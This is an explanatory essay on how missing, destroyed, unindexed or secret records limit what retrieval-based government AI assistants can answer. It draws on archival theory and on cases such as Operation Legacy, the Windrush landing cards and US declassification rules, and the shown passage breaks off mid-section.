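# Archival gaps in the records that government AI assistants answer from

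## What government AI assistants answer from, and what an archival gap is

A government AI assistant is a chatbot that an official body runs to answer questions from citizens, its own staff or researchers. Many of these assistants search a chosen body of official documents, called the grounding corpus, and a language model writes an answer from the results rather than from what it learned in training. An archival gap is something missing from that corpus, such as an event nobody wrote down, a file an office destroyed or a page engineers left out. Archivists have argued for decades about why records go missing, and the people who build search systems have a separate literature on why searches fail. Understanding what an assistant leaves out requires both.

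Government AI assistants have moved quickly from trial to ordinary use. Britain made GOV.UK Chat available to users of the government's phone app in March 2026, without publicity, and officially launched it in May, according to Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). By the end of September, the United States also had an official chatbot, America.gov, which the administration wants to make the main portal for federal services, according to Washenko's *There's now an official US government AI chatbot* (2026).

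### From a question to an answer

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) gives "How do I apply for a UTR?" as the sample question in its official record of GOV.UK Chat. A UTR, or Unique Taxpayer Reference, is the number the British tax office uses to identify someone who files a tax return. A plumber who has just become self-employed needs one but probably doesn't know which government page explains how to get it.

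Most of the work happens before the plumber types anything. When a department publishes or changes a page, software splits it into chunks, which are passages that the system can store and compare one at a time. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) describes splitting pages at their headings, so that each chunk is a coherent section and keeps the headings above it. Without those headings, a paragraph about deadlines could be about any tax.

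An embedding model, a neural network trained for this task, then turns each chunk into a vector, which is a long list of numbers that marks a point in a space of many dimensions. Texts with similar meanings should be near one another in that space. For example, a chunk about registering for Self Assessment should be close to a question about getting a tax number, even though they share almost no words. The chunks and their vectors go into the searchable index.

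When the question comes in, the same embedding model turns it into a vector as well. It has to be the same model, because a position in one model's space means nothing in another's. The UK government's guidance on the method, *AI Insights*, accordingly warns developers that if they change the chunking or the embedding they must index every chunk again. Software then scores the chunks against the question, commonly by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the question's vector q and the chunk's vector c:

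cos(q, c) = (q · c) / (|q| × |c|)

A two-dimensional example shows how the score works. If the question's vector is (3, 4), a chunk at (4, 3) scores (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, close to the maximum of 1. A chunk at (4, −3) scores (12 − 12) / 25 = 0, which means no relation. Real vectors have far more dimensions, but the arithmetic is the same.

The software selects the best few chunks. Developers may have it re-rank them first; the Government Digital Service team weights document types so that current and relevant material ranks higher. The software then inserts the text of each result into the model's prompt alongside the question, as GOV.UK Chat's developers describe in *Suitability of using Search API V2 for retrieval* (2025). The model writes a reply from those passages, and the plumber gets a few sentences with links to the source pages. Engineers call this procedure retrieval-augmented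 generation (RAG).

The model works from a handful of passages, which the search ranks only against each other, so some chunk always comes first. If no department had ever written a page about UTRs, a plain nearest-match search would still return the closest chunks it had, perhaps on registering for VAT. Unless the developers have set a minimum score, the model itself has to decline to answer.

Governments could instead have let a general model answer from memory, or fine-tuned one by training it further on official text. *AI Insights* argues against both. A model with fixed training data tends to invent plausible facts when a question falls outside that data, and retraining it every time a rule changes is slow and expensive. An index can take in a new page on the day it is published. It can also drop a page, whereas making a trained model unlearn a document is expensive. Government Digital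 Service's *GOV.UK Chat* gives the site's frequent changes as the reason for preferring RAG to fine-tuning. Retrieval also lets an assistant link to its sources, and participants in pre-launch research told the Government Digital Service that they valued being able to go straight to the source guidance.

These are good reasons, but none of them concerns whether the corpus is complete, and the design makes an incomplete corpus matter more. A model that answers from its training data might draw on a newspaper report of an event that no official file mentions. A RAG assistant is not supposed to do this, and DSIT records that GOV.UK Chat's prompt instructs the model to ignore its training data. That is a sensible protection against invention, but it also removes the only other source for a fact missing from the corpus. The protection is also only partial, since *AI Insights* acknowledges that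 a model may still make up details to smooth over incomplete or contradictory passages, and that bias in the indexed sources can carry through to the output.

How much a gap matters depends on whom the assistant serves. A public guidance assistant, such as GOV.UK Chat, answers citizens from published government guidance. A staff assistant answers officials from internal documents. One example is the US State Department's StateChat, which draws on the department's Foreign Affairs Manual and had more than 62,000 users by June 2026 (Smith, 2026, *State Department Publishes Generative AI Playbook Built Around StateChat Rollout*). An archive assistant, such as the European Parliament's Archibot, answers from digitised historical documents. An editor can write a missing guidance page, such as the one on UTRs, in an afternoon, but a missing file from 1962 may be permanently lost.

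### Records, archives and silences

Archivists use some ordinary words narrowly. A record is a document, in any medium, that a person or office makes or receives in the course of business and keeps as evidence of what they did. An archive is a body of records that someone has decided to keep permanently, or the institution that keeps them. Appraisal is deciding which records to keep permanently and which to destroy.

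The guidance behind GOV.UK Chat is not an archive by these definitions, because departments publish it for current use and overwrite it when the rules change. But someone still decides what to write, withdraw and make searchable, and archival theory is largely about such decisions.

The central term is archival silence, which the Society of American Archivists defines as a gap in the historical record caused by the absence or distortion of documentation, whether intentional or not. Readers tend to overlook distortion. A police file on a demonstrator, for example, preserves what the police thought worth noting about that person. The Society's entry quotes deGraffenreid (2024) to the effect that silences also exist within the records of dominant groups, which reflect those groups' perceptions of other people rather than the lives those people led.

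Some archival gaps are very large. In the 2021 collection *Archival Silences*, Moss and Thomas roughly estimate that someone looking for the service record of a British soldier of the First World War probably has a 25 per cent chance of finding it. They say that someone looking for a particular enslaved person shipped from Africa to America or the Caribbean has no chance.

Much of this literature goes back to the Haitian historian Michel-Rolph Trouillot, who argued in *Silencing the Past* (1995) that silences enter history at four moments: fact creation (the making of sources), fact assembly (the making of archives), fact retrieval (the making of narratives), and retrospective significance (the making of history "in the final instance"). In an invented example, workers at a government dockyard walk out, and the clerk who writes up the day records only the manager's version. Forty years later,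 an archivist keeps the yard's board minutes and pulps its letters of complaint. A historian with two weeks in the reading room builds a chapter on the minutes, and the country eventually remembers the yard for its ships.

Trouillot had historians in mind when he described the making of narratives. With an archive assistant, ranking software picks the sources and a model writes a narrative from them within seconds. Moss and Thomas concentrate on the making of sources and archives because archivists and record creators mostly control those. An institution that runs its own assistant also becomes responsible for part of the making of narratives, because its staff choose the chunking and ranking that determine which documents a user is likely to hear about. Decker (2013), whom the Society of American Archivists also quotes, observed that some silences come from how a researcher samples the records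 rather than from the records themselves, and an assistant samples in this way when it passes only the few highest-ranked chunks to the model.

Writers disagree about how much intent the word "silence" implies. Trouillot described silencing as something people do to a fact, as "a silencer silences a gun". The Society's definition also allows for accidental silences. Moss and Thomas read Trouillot more mildly, as including things left out only because nobody thought them important at the time. The wider sense, which includes unintended gaps, is more useful for assistants because the person reading an answer loses the same fact either way. Motive matters when someone tries to repair the gap, because an office that destroyed its files to protect itself will not help reconstruct them.

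Trouillot's scheme shows where losses happen. The usual image for how much is lost comes from *Claiming Less, Delivering More*, a 1997 paper by the South African archivist Verne Harris. Harris was attacking the idea, common among colleagues, that archives reflect reality and hold the nation's memory. Harris argued that even if South Africa kept every record anyone made, it would have only a sliver of a window into the country's experience. Officials destroy or lose many of those records, so archivists select from "a sliver of a sliver". Archivists keep only a small part of that, and the National Archives was then aiming to preserve five per cent of public records. Some of what they keep will decay, which leaves researchers with a sliver of a sliver of a sliver. Harris adds in a footnote that even this is seldom more than partially described.

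In the same paper, Harris calls the remainder precious and points out that people depend on it to prove their civic, legal and property rights. The remainder is also not a random sample. In a later essay, *The archival sliver*, Harris argued that archives both express the prevailing relations of power and are instruments of them. If that is right, a consistently smaller share of the record survives for some people than for others.

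### How losses multiply

A sliver of a sliver is a fraction of a fraction, and it helps to write the image out as arithmetic. The chance that an event reaches an assistant's answer is the product of its chances of getting through each stage on the way:

P(answer) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2, given 1) × P(stage 3, given 1 and 2) × …

Each factor is the chance of passing a stage given that the earlier stages were passed, which can differ greatly from the overall rate for that stage. Suppose an archive has digitised a tenth of its files but more than half of those that historians often request. For an often-requested file, the factor for digitisation is then more than a half rather than a tenth.

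Suppose, using illustrative figures, that the dockyard has 1,000 decisions at head office and 1,000 grievances on the quay, all equally worth knowing about. To reach the assistant, each must pass six stages: someone records it, the record survives, the assistant's users are allowed to see it, the archive digitises and describes it, engineers add it to the index, and the search returns it. Head-office decisions pass each stage with probability 0.9, and quayside grievances with probability 0.7.

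| After this stage | Head-office decisions left | Quayside grievances left | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 900 | 700 | 1.3 |
| Kept | 810 | 490 | 1.7 |
| Open | 729 | 343 | 2.1 |
| Digitised and described | 656 | 240 | 2.7 |
| Indexed | 590 | 168 | 3.5 |
| Retrieved | 531 | 118 | 4.5 |

About 53 per cent of the decisions survive, but only about 12 per cent of the grievances. An auditor who examined any one stage, such as the digitisation programme, would find survival rates of 90 and 70 per cent, a disadvantage of about 1.3 to 1, and might reasonably call it mild. Over six stages, the disadvantage grows to about 4.5 to 1. The two groups started equal, but 82 per cent of the events the assistant can draw on are now head office's.

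The table also shows that repairing only the last stage has a limited effect. If the assistant's search never missed anything in its index, the final row would return to 590 against 168. The assistant could then find more of the grievances, but 832 would still be out of reach.

An archive assistant faces all six stages, but a public guidance assistant does not. Current web guidance is digital from the start and open to everyone, so several of its factors are close to 1. If only three stages caused any loss, at the same invented rates, the gap would be 2.1 to 1.

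The model's simplifications can make its estimate too low or too high. An event can leave more than one record. If it leaves three, and each independently has a 12 per cent chance of reaching the answer, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.88³, or roughly 32 per cent. But copies are often lost together. A single fire in Malawi's Secretariat in 1919 destroyed most of the government's records since 1891, as Moss and Thomas recount, and three copies kept in that building would have been no safer than one.

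Real rates are also hard to put into the formula. The five per cent target that Harris cites is far lower than 0.7, but it can't simply be used as a factor because it is an average over all public records, including routine paperwork. A cabinet decision presumably had a much better chance than one in twenty of being kept. Nobody can measure the first factor directly, because that would require a list of everything that happened, including what no one wrote down. The model shows how disadvantages accumulate, but calculating a percentage for any actual archive would require a great deal of evidence from outside that archive.

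### Three faults that look alike

A fact can be missing from an assistant's answer for three quite different reasons. These look the same to the user, and both critics and defenders of an assistant often confuse them.

The record may never have existed. Moss and Thomas report that after Iceland's three largest banks collapsed in 2008, a Special Investigation Commission found serious failures in how government offices kept e-mails, minutes and notes of conversations. If nobody took minutes at a meeting, better search cannot find them. Destroyed records pose the same problem in practice, except that a disposal list may survive to show that they existed.

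A record can also exist but be missing from the assistant's index. *Suitability of using Search API V2 for retrieval* notes that, as of March 2025, GOV.UK Chat's chunking code did not yet handle every type of document on the site. A page could therefore be public, current and easy to find through the ordinary search box while the chatbot had no access to it. Fixing this kind of gap takes some programming, whereas records held only on paper need a scanning budget.

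The search can also fail to return a passage that is in the index. *AI Insights* attributes this to poorly indexed documents, noisy data and weak similarity measures. The Government Digital Service team reports that searching by meaning copes well with the different ways people phrase a question, though "some edge cases remain", which may include a plumber's request for "my tax number thing".

An engineer with access to the system can usually tell these apart by working backwards. The engineer first searches the index for the exact wording of a passage that should be there. If the passage turns up, retrieval is at fault. If it doesn't, the engineer checks the catalogue, the website and the shelves, and a document found there was never indexed. If none of those places has it, the search moves to newspapers, other countries' archives or the memories of people who were present, and has no natural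 end. After a wrong diagnosis, a team can waste months tuning the ranking for a record that no one ever made, or an archive can commission interviews to replace a file that a filter had excluded.

The assistant cannot run these checks using only its index. An empty search does not establish that no record exists, so the assistant has grounds to report only that it searched a particular set of documents and found nothing.

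## What the state writes down, keeps and destroys

Offices make records to get work done, not to describe a country. A tax office lists the people who owe it money, and an army paymaster lists the soldiers he has to pay. A file mostly contains what the office needed to know to deal with someone. Stanley Griffin, who teaches archival studies at the University of the West Indies, writes in Moss and Thomas's collection that all the records in Jamaica's archives relate to the business of plantation, including the profits of merchant houses and the management of assets. Those assets included enslaved people. An assistant that searched such ledgers might find what an estate paid for a man, but nobody at the estate had any reason to record what he thought about being sold.

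Government offices also shape what their records contain when they collect information. In the same collection, Mette Seidelin and Christian Larsen describe Danish case files on abused children, for which the authorities decided what to ask and which answers were important enough to record. They often left out the children's own words because they did not consider them valuable, so a file can survive intact and still lack the child's account.

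### Deaths without a category

Forms narrow the record further, because a clerk can easily record only what the form provides for. On an American death certificate, for example, a doctor or coroner writes the cause of death, which statisticians then translate into a code for the national statistics. One group of codes, "legal intervention", covers deaths caused by police, but the standard certificate has no box for police involvement. If the certifier writes only that someone died of a gunshot wound to the chest, statisticians code the death as an ordinary homicide.

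For decades, no federal agency had a reliable count of people killed by police. Journalists and campaigners began compiling their own counts from news reports and public records. In 2021, *Fatal police violence by race and state in the USA*, a paper in *The Lancet* by the GBD 2019 Police Violence US Subnational Collaborators, used three of these databases to check the official figures. It estimated that police violence killed about 30,800 people between 1980 and 2018, while the government's vital statistics showed about 13,700. The higher number comes partly from a statistical model, because the outside databases do not reach back reliably to 1980, so it is more certain for recent years than for early ones. Even so, the official system appears to have missed more than half of the deaths.

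The FBI opened a new national collection on police use of force in 2019, but police forces choose whether to take part. An assistant that answered only from the older official tables could quote them exactly, link to the right page and still give less than half of the likely total.

### Reading along the grain

Historians of empire have long known that official papers are partial. They usually responded by reading "against the grain", searching police and court files for traces of the people whom officials wrote about but rarely listened to. In *Colonial Archives and the Arts of Governance*, the anthropologist Ann Laura Stoler (2002) argued that historians had moved to this too quickly. They first had to study what officials habitually wrote, whom they believed and what they always left out, including the archive's "consistencies of misinformation, omission, and mistake".

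Stoler studies the archive of the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia. The title pages of its files had long lists of earlier dossiers and decisions, which show what officials regarded as relevant and as precedent. Reports to the governor general often came from men who owed their rank to European learning and polished writing. The administration looked down on civil servants who knew too much about Java, and some of the local knowledge that reached the files was in footnotes. Officials wrote their sharpest criticism in the margins. They also wrote a great deal about the upbringing of children of mixed descent and whether local Europeans felt attached to the Netherlands, because these subjects worried them. The amount of paper on a subject is therefore a poor guide to what most of the colony's inhabitants cared about.

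Trouillot's four moments show where a fact can be lost as history is made. Stoler also examines the material that remains. A large set of files is evidence of an office's anxieties and routines, and its categories can mislead a reader even when no document is missing. Stoler warns that historians can easily take colonial terms out of their original setting and use them as their own explanations. A language model that summarises colonial reports could make the same mistake by repeating "unrest" where the people involved would have said "strike".

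The method can reveal how officials thought, but it cannot recover an event that none of them mentioned. It also requires seeing the whole file, including the cover sheet, the order of the papers and the comments in the margin. An assistant that retrieves only a few chunks may supply a paragraph from a confidently worded report without the note in which a superior criticized it in detail.

### How destruction becomes lawful

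Government offices plan to destroy most of the records they create. The US National Archives estimates that it keeps only 1 to 3 per cent of federal records permanently. For the rest, a retention schedule sets how long an office must keep each type of record.

In the United States, an agency's records officer describes a series of records, such as "closed complaint files", and proposes how long to keep it, perhaps seven years after the case closes. An archivist at the National Archives then appraises the series, asking whether it documents people's rights or significant government actions and whether researchers are likely to need it. The National Archives announces the proposal in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily journal, so that anyone can object. If the Archivist of the United States approves the proposal, it becomes a schedule that the agency must follow. Staff send permanent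 records to the National Archives and destroy temporary ones when the retention period ends, unless a lawsuit or an investigation requires them to keep the records longer. The National Archives issues general schedules for records that nearly every agency has, such as payroll files.

This procedure determines whether whole series of records are kept or destroyed. It doesn't require anyone to read individual files before shredding them, and there are millions, too many to read. The decision therefore depends on how well a few lines describe what the boxes contain.

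Public notice of a plan to destroy records sometimes changes the outcome. In 2015, Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which runs American immigration detention, proposed a schedule for destroying several series of records about detainees, including files on alleged sexual assaults. Thousands of people objected. The National Archives revised the schedule and approved it in 2019, but historians' associations and a watchdog group sued, and in 2021 federal judge Amit Mehta set the approval aside. The objectors succeeded only because they learned of the plan before the files were destroyed, and few schedules get this much attention.

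In Britain, the Public Records Act 1958 leaves departments to choose which of their records to preserve, under the guidance of the National Archives. Two cases show what can happen when an office sends its files outside that system, or follows the normal routine without noticing what the files contain.

### Files burned and files flown home

As British colonies approached independence, officials sorted their files to decide what the new governments would inherit. In 1961, the colonial secretary, Iain Macleod, instructed them to hold back papers that might embarrass the British government, expose informers or intelligence sources, or be misused by incoming ministers. In several colonies, staff separated "Legacy" files, which they could hand over, from "Watch" files, which they had to send to London or destroy. Historians call the programme Operation Legacy. Staff had instructions to burn papers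 to ash or sink them in weighted crates in deep water. If they removed a single sensitive file from a series, they were to put a dummy in its place so that the new government would not notice a gap.

According to Moss and Thomas, the British burned many sensitive local records in Malawi and shipped others to Britain. Before leaving office, the regime of Hastings Banda, the country's first independent government, also destroyed records to hide its wrongdoing.

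The files that reached Britain became known as the migrated archives. The Foreign Office kept them out of public view for decades. Their existence became public in 2011 because elderly Kenyans were suing the government over torture in detention camps during the Mau Mau uprising of the 1950s. Historians advising the claimants insisted more papers must exist. Officials then found about 8,800 files from 37 former colonies at Hanslope Park, a secure government site, and the total later rose to nearly 20,000. In 2013, Britain agreed to pay £19.9 million to more than 5,000 Kenyans.

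In 2011, Anthony Cary, a retired diplomat, investigated for the Foreign Office how it had overlooked its own holdings. His report, *The Migrated Archives*, describes an office that was only partly aware of the files. Officials had doubted whether they counted as British public records, since colonial governments had created them. Some staff found it convenient to accept that the files were unimportant, but Cary wrote that they also regarded them as "a sort of guilty secret". A search of the ordinary registers would not have found the files, so an assistant built on those registers would have missed them too.

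Some of the destroyed material can be traced because colonial officials filled in certificates listing what they had burned. A title on a certificate shows that a file existed, but usually little about its contents.

### The Windrush landing cards

Britain destroyed the Windrush landing cards, though no one has shown that it did so to hide anything. The Windrush generation are people who came to Britain from the Commonwealth, particularly the Caribbean, before 1973. They are named after the *Empire Windrush*, a ship that brought Caribbean migrants to England in 1948. The Immigration Act 1971, which came into force in 1973, gave those already settled in Britain indefinite leave to remain. But the government gave many of them no document to prove it, and the Home Office kept no record of who had this status, according to the National Audit Office's *Handling of the Windrush situation* (2018).

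Landing cards had recorded the arrival of some of these people. The Guardian's *Home Office destroyed Windrush landing cards, says ex-staffer* (2018) reported that a basement in Croydon had held thousands of these cards from the 1950s and 1960s, giving names, dates of arrival and sometimes the ship. An unnamed former employee said that when other searches failed, senior officers would ask for the basement key and look through the cards. Staff warned their managers against destroying them. The former employee had suggested digitising them, but managers told him there was no money and the cards were redundant.

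Politicians argued over which party was responsible. Channel 4's fact-checkers established that the UK Border Agency approved a plan to dispose of millions of paper records in June 2009, under a Labour government, and that the slips were destroyed in October 2010, under the coalition that followed. The agency's motive is less clear. CNN (2018) quoted the Home Office as saying that the Data Protection Act 1998 created a "legal obligation" not to keep personal data longer than necessary. The former employee believed that the new building had no room.

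*Fury over revelation that Home Office destroyed thousands of Windrush landing cards* (Casalicchio, 2018) reports a spokesperson's argument that the cards gave a date of entry but no reliable evidence of continued residence or immigration status. On the law, this is a fair point. *Windrush Lessons Learned Review* (Williams, 2020), the official inquiry into the scandal, reproduces a 2006 Home Office instruction that applicants had to show they were settled in Britain on 1 January 1973, and a card from 1961 cannot show that its owner was still there twelve years later.

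But the same instruction let staff accept "reasonably persuasive" evidence when conclusive documents were missing, for example evidence that someone had married and raised a family in Britain before 1973. By that standard, an official record of arrival should have been strong evidence alongside a few school or work records. If the former employee's account is accurate, caseworkers thought so too, since they went down to the basement to look for arrival records.

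The Home Office later said in a written answer to Parliament that the vast majority of people from independent Commonwealth countries did not have to complete landing cards before the 1971 Act took effect, and that officers had filled in only a very small number. Both this and *The Guardian*'s "thousands" can be true, because around 600,000 people came from the Commonwealth between the end of the war and 1973. Destroying the cards probably removed useful evidence for some people, but the failure to record anyone's status in 1973 affected far more, including those who never had a card.

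In the same answer, the Home Office said that it had made no decision to destroy Windrush information specifically, because it had never categorised any records that way. Papers about the Windrush generation followed the retention periods of the larger collections they sat in. Without such a category, nobody reviewing a disposal plan would have seen a reason to set these papers aside.

### Papers for every year

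Few people asked for the missing records, so their absence did little harm until governments began using employers, landlords, banks and public services to check immigration status, especially through the Immigration Acts of 2014 and 2016. People who had lived in Britain since childhood then had to prove a status that the state had given them without recording it.

Williams found that Home Office staff at times asked for evidence for each year of residence, often more than 40 years, and sometimes for more than one document per year. Lucy Moreton, who led a union of immigration staff, told the Home Affairs Committee's *Windrush Children* (2018) inquiry that requests for four documents a year were common for the most recent 14 years. Adrian Berry, an immigration barrister, told the same hearing that official guidance did not specify four. He also pointed out that government departments held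 much of the best evidence, such as National Insurance and pension records, and could have checked it.

One woman, whom Williams calls Ms C, told the Home Office in 2013 that she had lived in Britain for over 41 years. It refused her for lack of evidence, and the benefits department later suspended her pension credit. When officials accepted her case in May 2018, the evidence included tax and benefits records from 1971 to 2015. Another woman, Gloria, lost her job as a care worker in 2011 and spent seven years trying to prove her identity. A taskforce that the government created after the scandal broke settled her case within an hour, without asking for more documents. Better records in 1973 would have prevented much of this, but so would checking other departments' files or believing people.

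The former employee told The Guardian that after the cards were gone, applicants received a standard letter saying that staff had searched and could find "no trace" of them. Judy Griffith, who came from Barbados in 1963 aged nine, was told repeatedly that she was not on the system. She pointed out that there were no computers when she arrived. Officials treated the missing record as evidence against her, and because her status was disputed, she could not visit her dying mother or attend the funeral.

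The same gaps make it hard to count the victims. The Home Office reviewed 11,800 cases of Caribbean Commonwealth nationals whom it had detained or removed since 2002. The National Audit Office reports that the review found 164 people whose files contained some indication that they might have been in Britain before 1973. The Home Office considered that it had most likely acted wrongfully in 18 of these cases. But the review could find only people whose files mentioned an early arrival, and those with the thinnest files were most exposed to wrongful removal. The auditors also criticised the department for deciding, on weak evidence, to limit the review to Caribbean nationals. Williams concluded that the true number of victims may never be known.

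### Messages that delete themselves

Officials now do much of their work on systems that can destroy a record before any archivist sees it. In March 2025, senior members of the US government discussed imminent strikes on Yemen in a group on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and accidentally included the editor of *The Atlantic*, Jeffrey Goldberg. Goldberg reported that some of the messages were set to disappear after one week and others after four. Federal law gives officials 20 days to copy a message from an unofficial account to an official one, so a message set to disappear after one week is gone 13 days before the deadline. A federal judge, James Boasberg, ordered the agencies involved to preserve the messages they still had, but such an order cannot restore messages that have already been deleted.

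A dispute in 2026 concerned the duty to keep records at all. In April, the Justice Department argued that Congress had exceeded its constitutional powers in passing the Presidential Records Act of 1978, which makes a president's official papers public property. The American Historical Association and the watchdog American Oversight sued. In May, Judge John Bates found the law "likely constitutional" and ordered White House staff to comply with it, according to Scientific American's *History depends on records that weren't built to last*. The article also mentions reports that Britain's prime minister, Keir Starmer, used disappearing WhatsApp messages.

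Archives that do receive the messages struggle with the volume. In 2024, the US National Archives took in 463 terabytes of electronic records for permanent keeping, Scientific American reports. Its main method for e-mail, Capstone, sorts accounts by the holder's rank instead of reading individual messages. Agencies keep the e-mail of designated senior officials permanently and can delete most other staff's after seven years. This is cheap, hard to manipulate and probably catches most major decisions, but it favours the perspective of senior officials. If the Home Office had used such a rule, a junior employee's e-mailed warning about the landing cards would have lasted only if it had reached a senior inbox.

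Software could instead judge messages by their content. *Archives and AI* (Colavizza, Blanke and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, describes a 2016 experiment in which classifiers learned to reproduce experts' decisions about which e-mails had business value. Language models have improved greatly since then, and applying an archivist's judgement to millions of messages is now realistic. But a system trained on archivists' decisions will also repeat their oversights across all the messages it sorts.

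### Records that a model wrote

AI now also helps create the records. In January 2025, the British government announced Minute, a tool that transcribes meetings and drafts summaries for officials. American police forces use Draft One, a tool from the equipment company Axon that turns body camera audio into a draft report for the officer to edit and sign.

These tools may fill some old gaps. The inquiry into Iceland's banks found that government offices there kept poor minutes, and an imperfect summary is usually better than none. Software can also record a junior colleague's objection that a tired note-taker would have left out.

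The transcription mistakes, however, look just like the rest of the record. In *Careless Whisper*, Allison Koenecke and colleagues (2024) tested a 2023 version of OpenAI's Whisper transcription system and found that about 1 per cent of its transcriptions contained whole phrases that nobody had spoken. This happened more often with speakers who had aphasia, a language disorder. Newer systems may well do better, but even a rare error matters more once it becomes part of the official account.

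Suppose an engineer at a planning meeting says a bridge needs another inspection, but the AI summary records that the team agreed to proceed. The organiser skims the summary and files it, and the office deletes the recording after a month. Two years later, someone asks the department's AI assistant whether anyone had raised concerns. It retrieves the summary and answers, with a correct citation, that the team agreed to proceed. An official copies this answer into a briefing, which also goes into the collection the assistant searches. The next search finds two documents that seem to corroborate each other, although both rely on the same inaccurate sentence in the summary.

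Someone could catch the error by comparing the summary with the recording or the first draft, if either still exists. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported in 2025 that Axon had designed Draft One not to keep its original drafts, so an outsider reading the final report could not tell which sentences came from the software. That October, California enacted Senate Bill 524, which requires its police to disclose when AI helped to write a report and to keep the first AI draft for as long as the report itself. This is a sensible model for other official records, and storing the drafts costs little because text takes up almost no space.

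### The case for keeping less

States should not try to record and keep everything. They could not succeed, and a state that came close would be a surveillance state. In the German-occupied Netherlands, population registers that listed people's religion helped the occupiers find Jewish residents, and in 1943 members of the resistance attacked the Amsterdam registry to destroy its cards. People also have ordinary reasons to want to be forgotten. Moss and Thomas mention the Australian novelist Patrick White, who destroyed the letters he received and urged his friends to destroy the ones he sent them.

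Windrush supports part of this argument. When the Home Office refused a person's application, it automatically placed them in a "migration refusal pool" and shared the data with other public bodies, which could then take away their driving licence or benefits. The National Audit Office and the immigration inspectorate had raised concerns about the quality of this data several times since 2014, but the department declined the inspectorate's recommendation to clean it up. In these cases, a person would have been better off if the state had held no record.

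Yet records made to control people sometimes become the evidence that helps them. Brazil's military dictatorship kept political police files on its opponents, and people it persecuted later needed official records to claim compensation. In Moss and Thomas's collection, Renato Venancio and Adalson Nascimento report that 9,000 requests were still pending 41 years after the country's amnesty, and suggest that the loss of such records may be one reason. An office that destroys a file to protect the people in it may be right, but it seldom asks them and can rarely know what they will need to prove later.

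The principle of keeping personal records only as long as necessary can work unevenly. The Home Office argued that it could not justify keeping landing cards, which recorded people's dates of arrival, but then expected the same people to have kept their own papers for 40 years.

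## Secrecy, declassification and which assistant may see what

Governments keep some records secret for decades, and an assistant for the public cannot search those. Assistants for officials are limited too, because a chatbot on an ordinary office network must not hold secret documents. The United States is the easiest place to see how declassification works, because it has published detailed rules for it and some measurements of how its officials apply them.

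### How a record becomes secret

Security classification means marking a record as secret. American officials use three levels. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) defines them by the harm a leak could reasonably be expected to do to national security: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret.

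Only officials with delegated authority may decide that a new kind of information is secret. They write guides that tell everyone else how to mark documents on a subject. The oversight office examined nine of these guides in the 2024 fiscal year and found eight deficient. Two did not give a secrecy level for each item of information. Three lacked specific reasons for secrecy or left too much of the decision to the person using the guide. Vague guides probably lead to too much secrecy, because officials risk a security breach if they mark a document too low but usually risk nothing if they mark it too high.

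The official who first classifies information also sets a date for its declassification. That date can be up to 25 years away, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest*, and if the official sets none, the information is declassified after 10 years.

### Twenty-five years, with exceptions

Under section 3.3 of the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2010), classified records of permanent historical value are generally declassified automatically on 31 December of the year they turn 25, "whether or not the records have been reviewed". A cable (a formal message between the State Department and an embassy) sent in March 1998 would have been declassified at the end of 2023. Records from 2001 reach the limit on 31 December 2026.

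Agencies can prevent automatic declassification by claiming an exemption. The National Archives' *Exemptions from Automatic Declassification* explains that an agency head may exempt specific information on nine grounds if its release would be expected to damage national security. One ground protects confidential human sources, and another covers information that would help someone build weapons of mass destruction. Exempted information gets a later deadline, and some agencies may keep certain information secret for 50 or 75 years.

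The exemptions make automatic declassification laborious. An agency can't tell which lines to exempt without reading the records, so its staff try to read them all before the deadline. Many documents also contain information that belongs to another agency. If an embassy cable quotes a CIA assessment, the State Department's reviewer has to refer the cable to the CIA and wait for its review. The State Department's *Report to Congress on FRUS for 2025* says that reviews by other agencies often take a decade or more. FRUS is *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the government's published selection of diplomatic documents.

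The State Department has reduced the number of referrals it receives. Under *Updated Department of State Declassification Referral Waiver* (Powers, 2026), other agencies no longer need to refer most of the department's information from before 2006. They must still refer several categories regardless of age, including information from confidential sources, classified comments about members of royal families, and policy discussions about NATO and arms control.

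Even after a record is declassified, the public may have to wait for it. In October 2026, the National Archives announced in *NARA and Declassification* (2026) 107 groups of records that had completed declassification, but warned that some might still contain sensitive information needing further review. The State Department's central files for 1980 had not reached the National Archives by late 2024, according to the Office of the Historian's *Advisory Committee on Historical Diplomatic Documentation December 9-10, 2024 Minutes* (2024). One problem was that the electronic versions carried two different secrecy markings, which caused errors in the archive's database.

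Britain sets a deadline for transferring files but not for ending their secrecy. Under the Public Records Act, as amended, departments must send records selected for preservation to the National Archives within 20 years, unless a minister approves a request to hold them longer. The limit was 30 years before a gradual reduction began in 2013. If nobody acts, an American record's classification expires, at least on paper, whereas a British file stays where it is, as the colonial files at Hanslope Park did for decades.

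### Asking for a record

People can also request records without waiting for a deadline. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records, though the Act has nine exemptions of its own. Section 3.5 of the White House order requires an agency to review a secret document for release if the requester describes it precisely enough for staff to find it. This helps a historian who has seen a cable mentioned in another file, but someone who does not know the cable exists can hardly describe it. An agency may also redact a document, removing the sensitive parts before releasing it.

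*The Freedom of Information Act Ombudsman 2026 Report for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), by the Office of Government Information Services (OGIS), compares 25 departments and agencies. Their combined backlog of FOIA requests rose from 255,890 to 324,543 in a year, while their full-time FOIA staff fell by 16 per cent. At the State Department, the backlog rose from 21,615 to 27,619 and the staff fell from 264 to 195. These figures are numbers of requests, each of which may concern one page or thousands, and they exclude records awaiting review at 25 years.

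Software accounts for some of the growth in requests. The State Department's *Chief FOIA Officer Report* (2025) mentions one requester who submitted 500 requests within a few minutes. It also reports that lawsuits involve about 1 per cent of the department's requests but take up about 90 per cent of its reviewers' resources. People who can afford a lawyer therefore have a large influence on which records are released. Because the department puts nearly everything it releases online, they also influence what an archive assistant can later search.

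### A model for old cables

The State Department's reviewers read more than 100,000 diplomatic cables a year. Jeffery Charlston, who runs the review division, wrote in Perspectives on History (2023) that they will have to read more than 650,000 by 2030. Secret e-mails are increasing even faster. In October 2022, the department began testing whether a machine-learning model could do part of the review.

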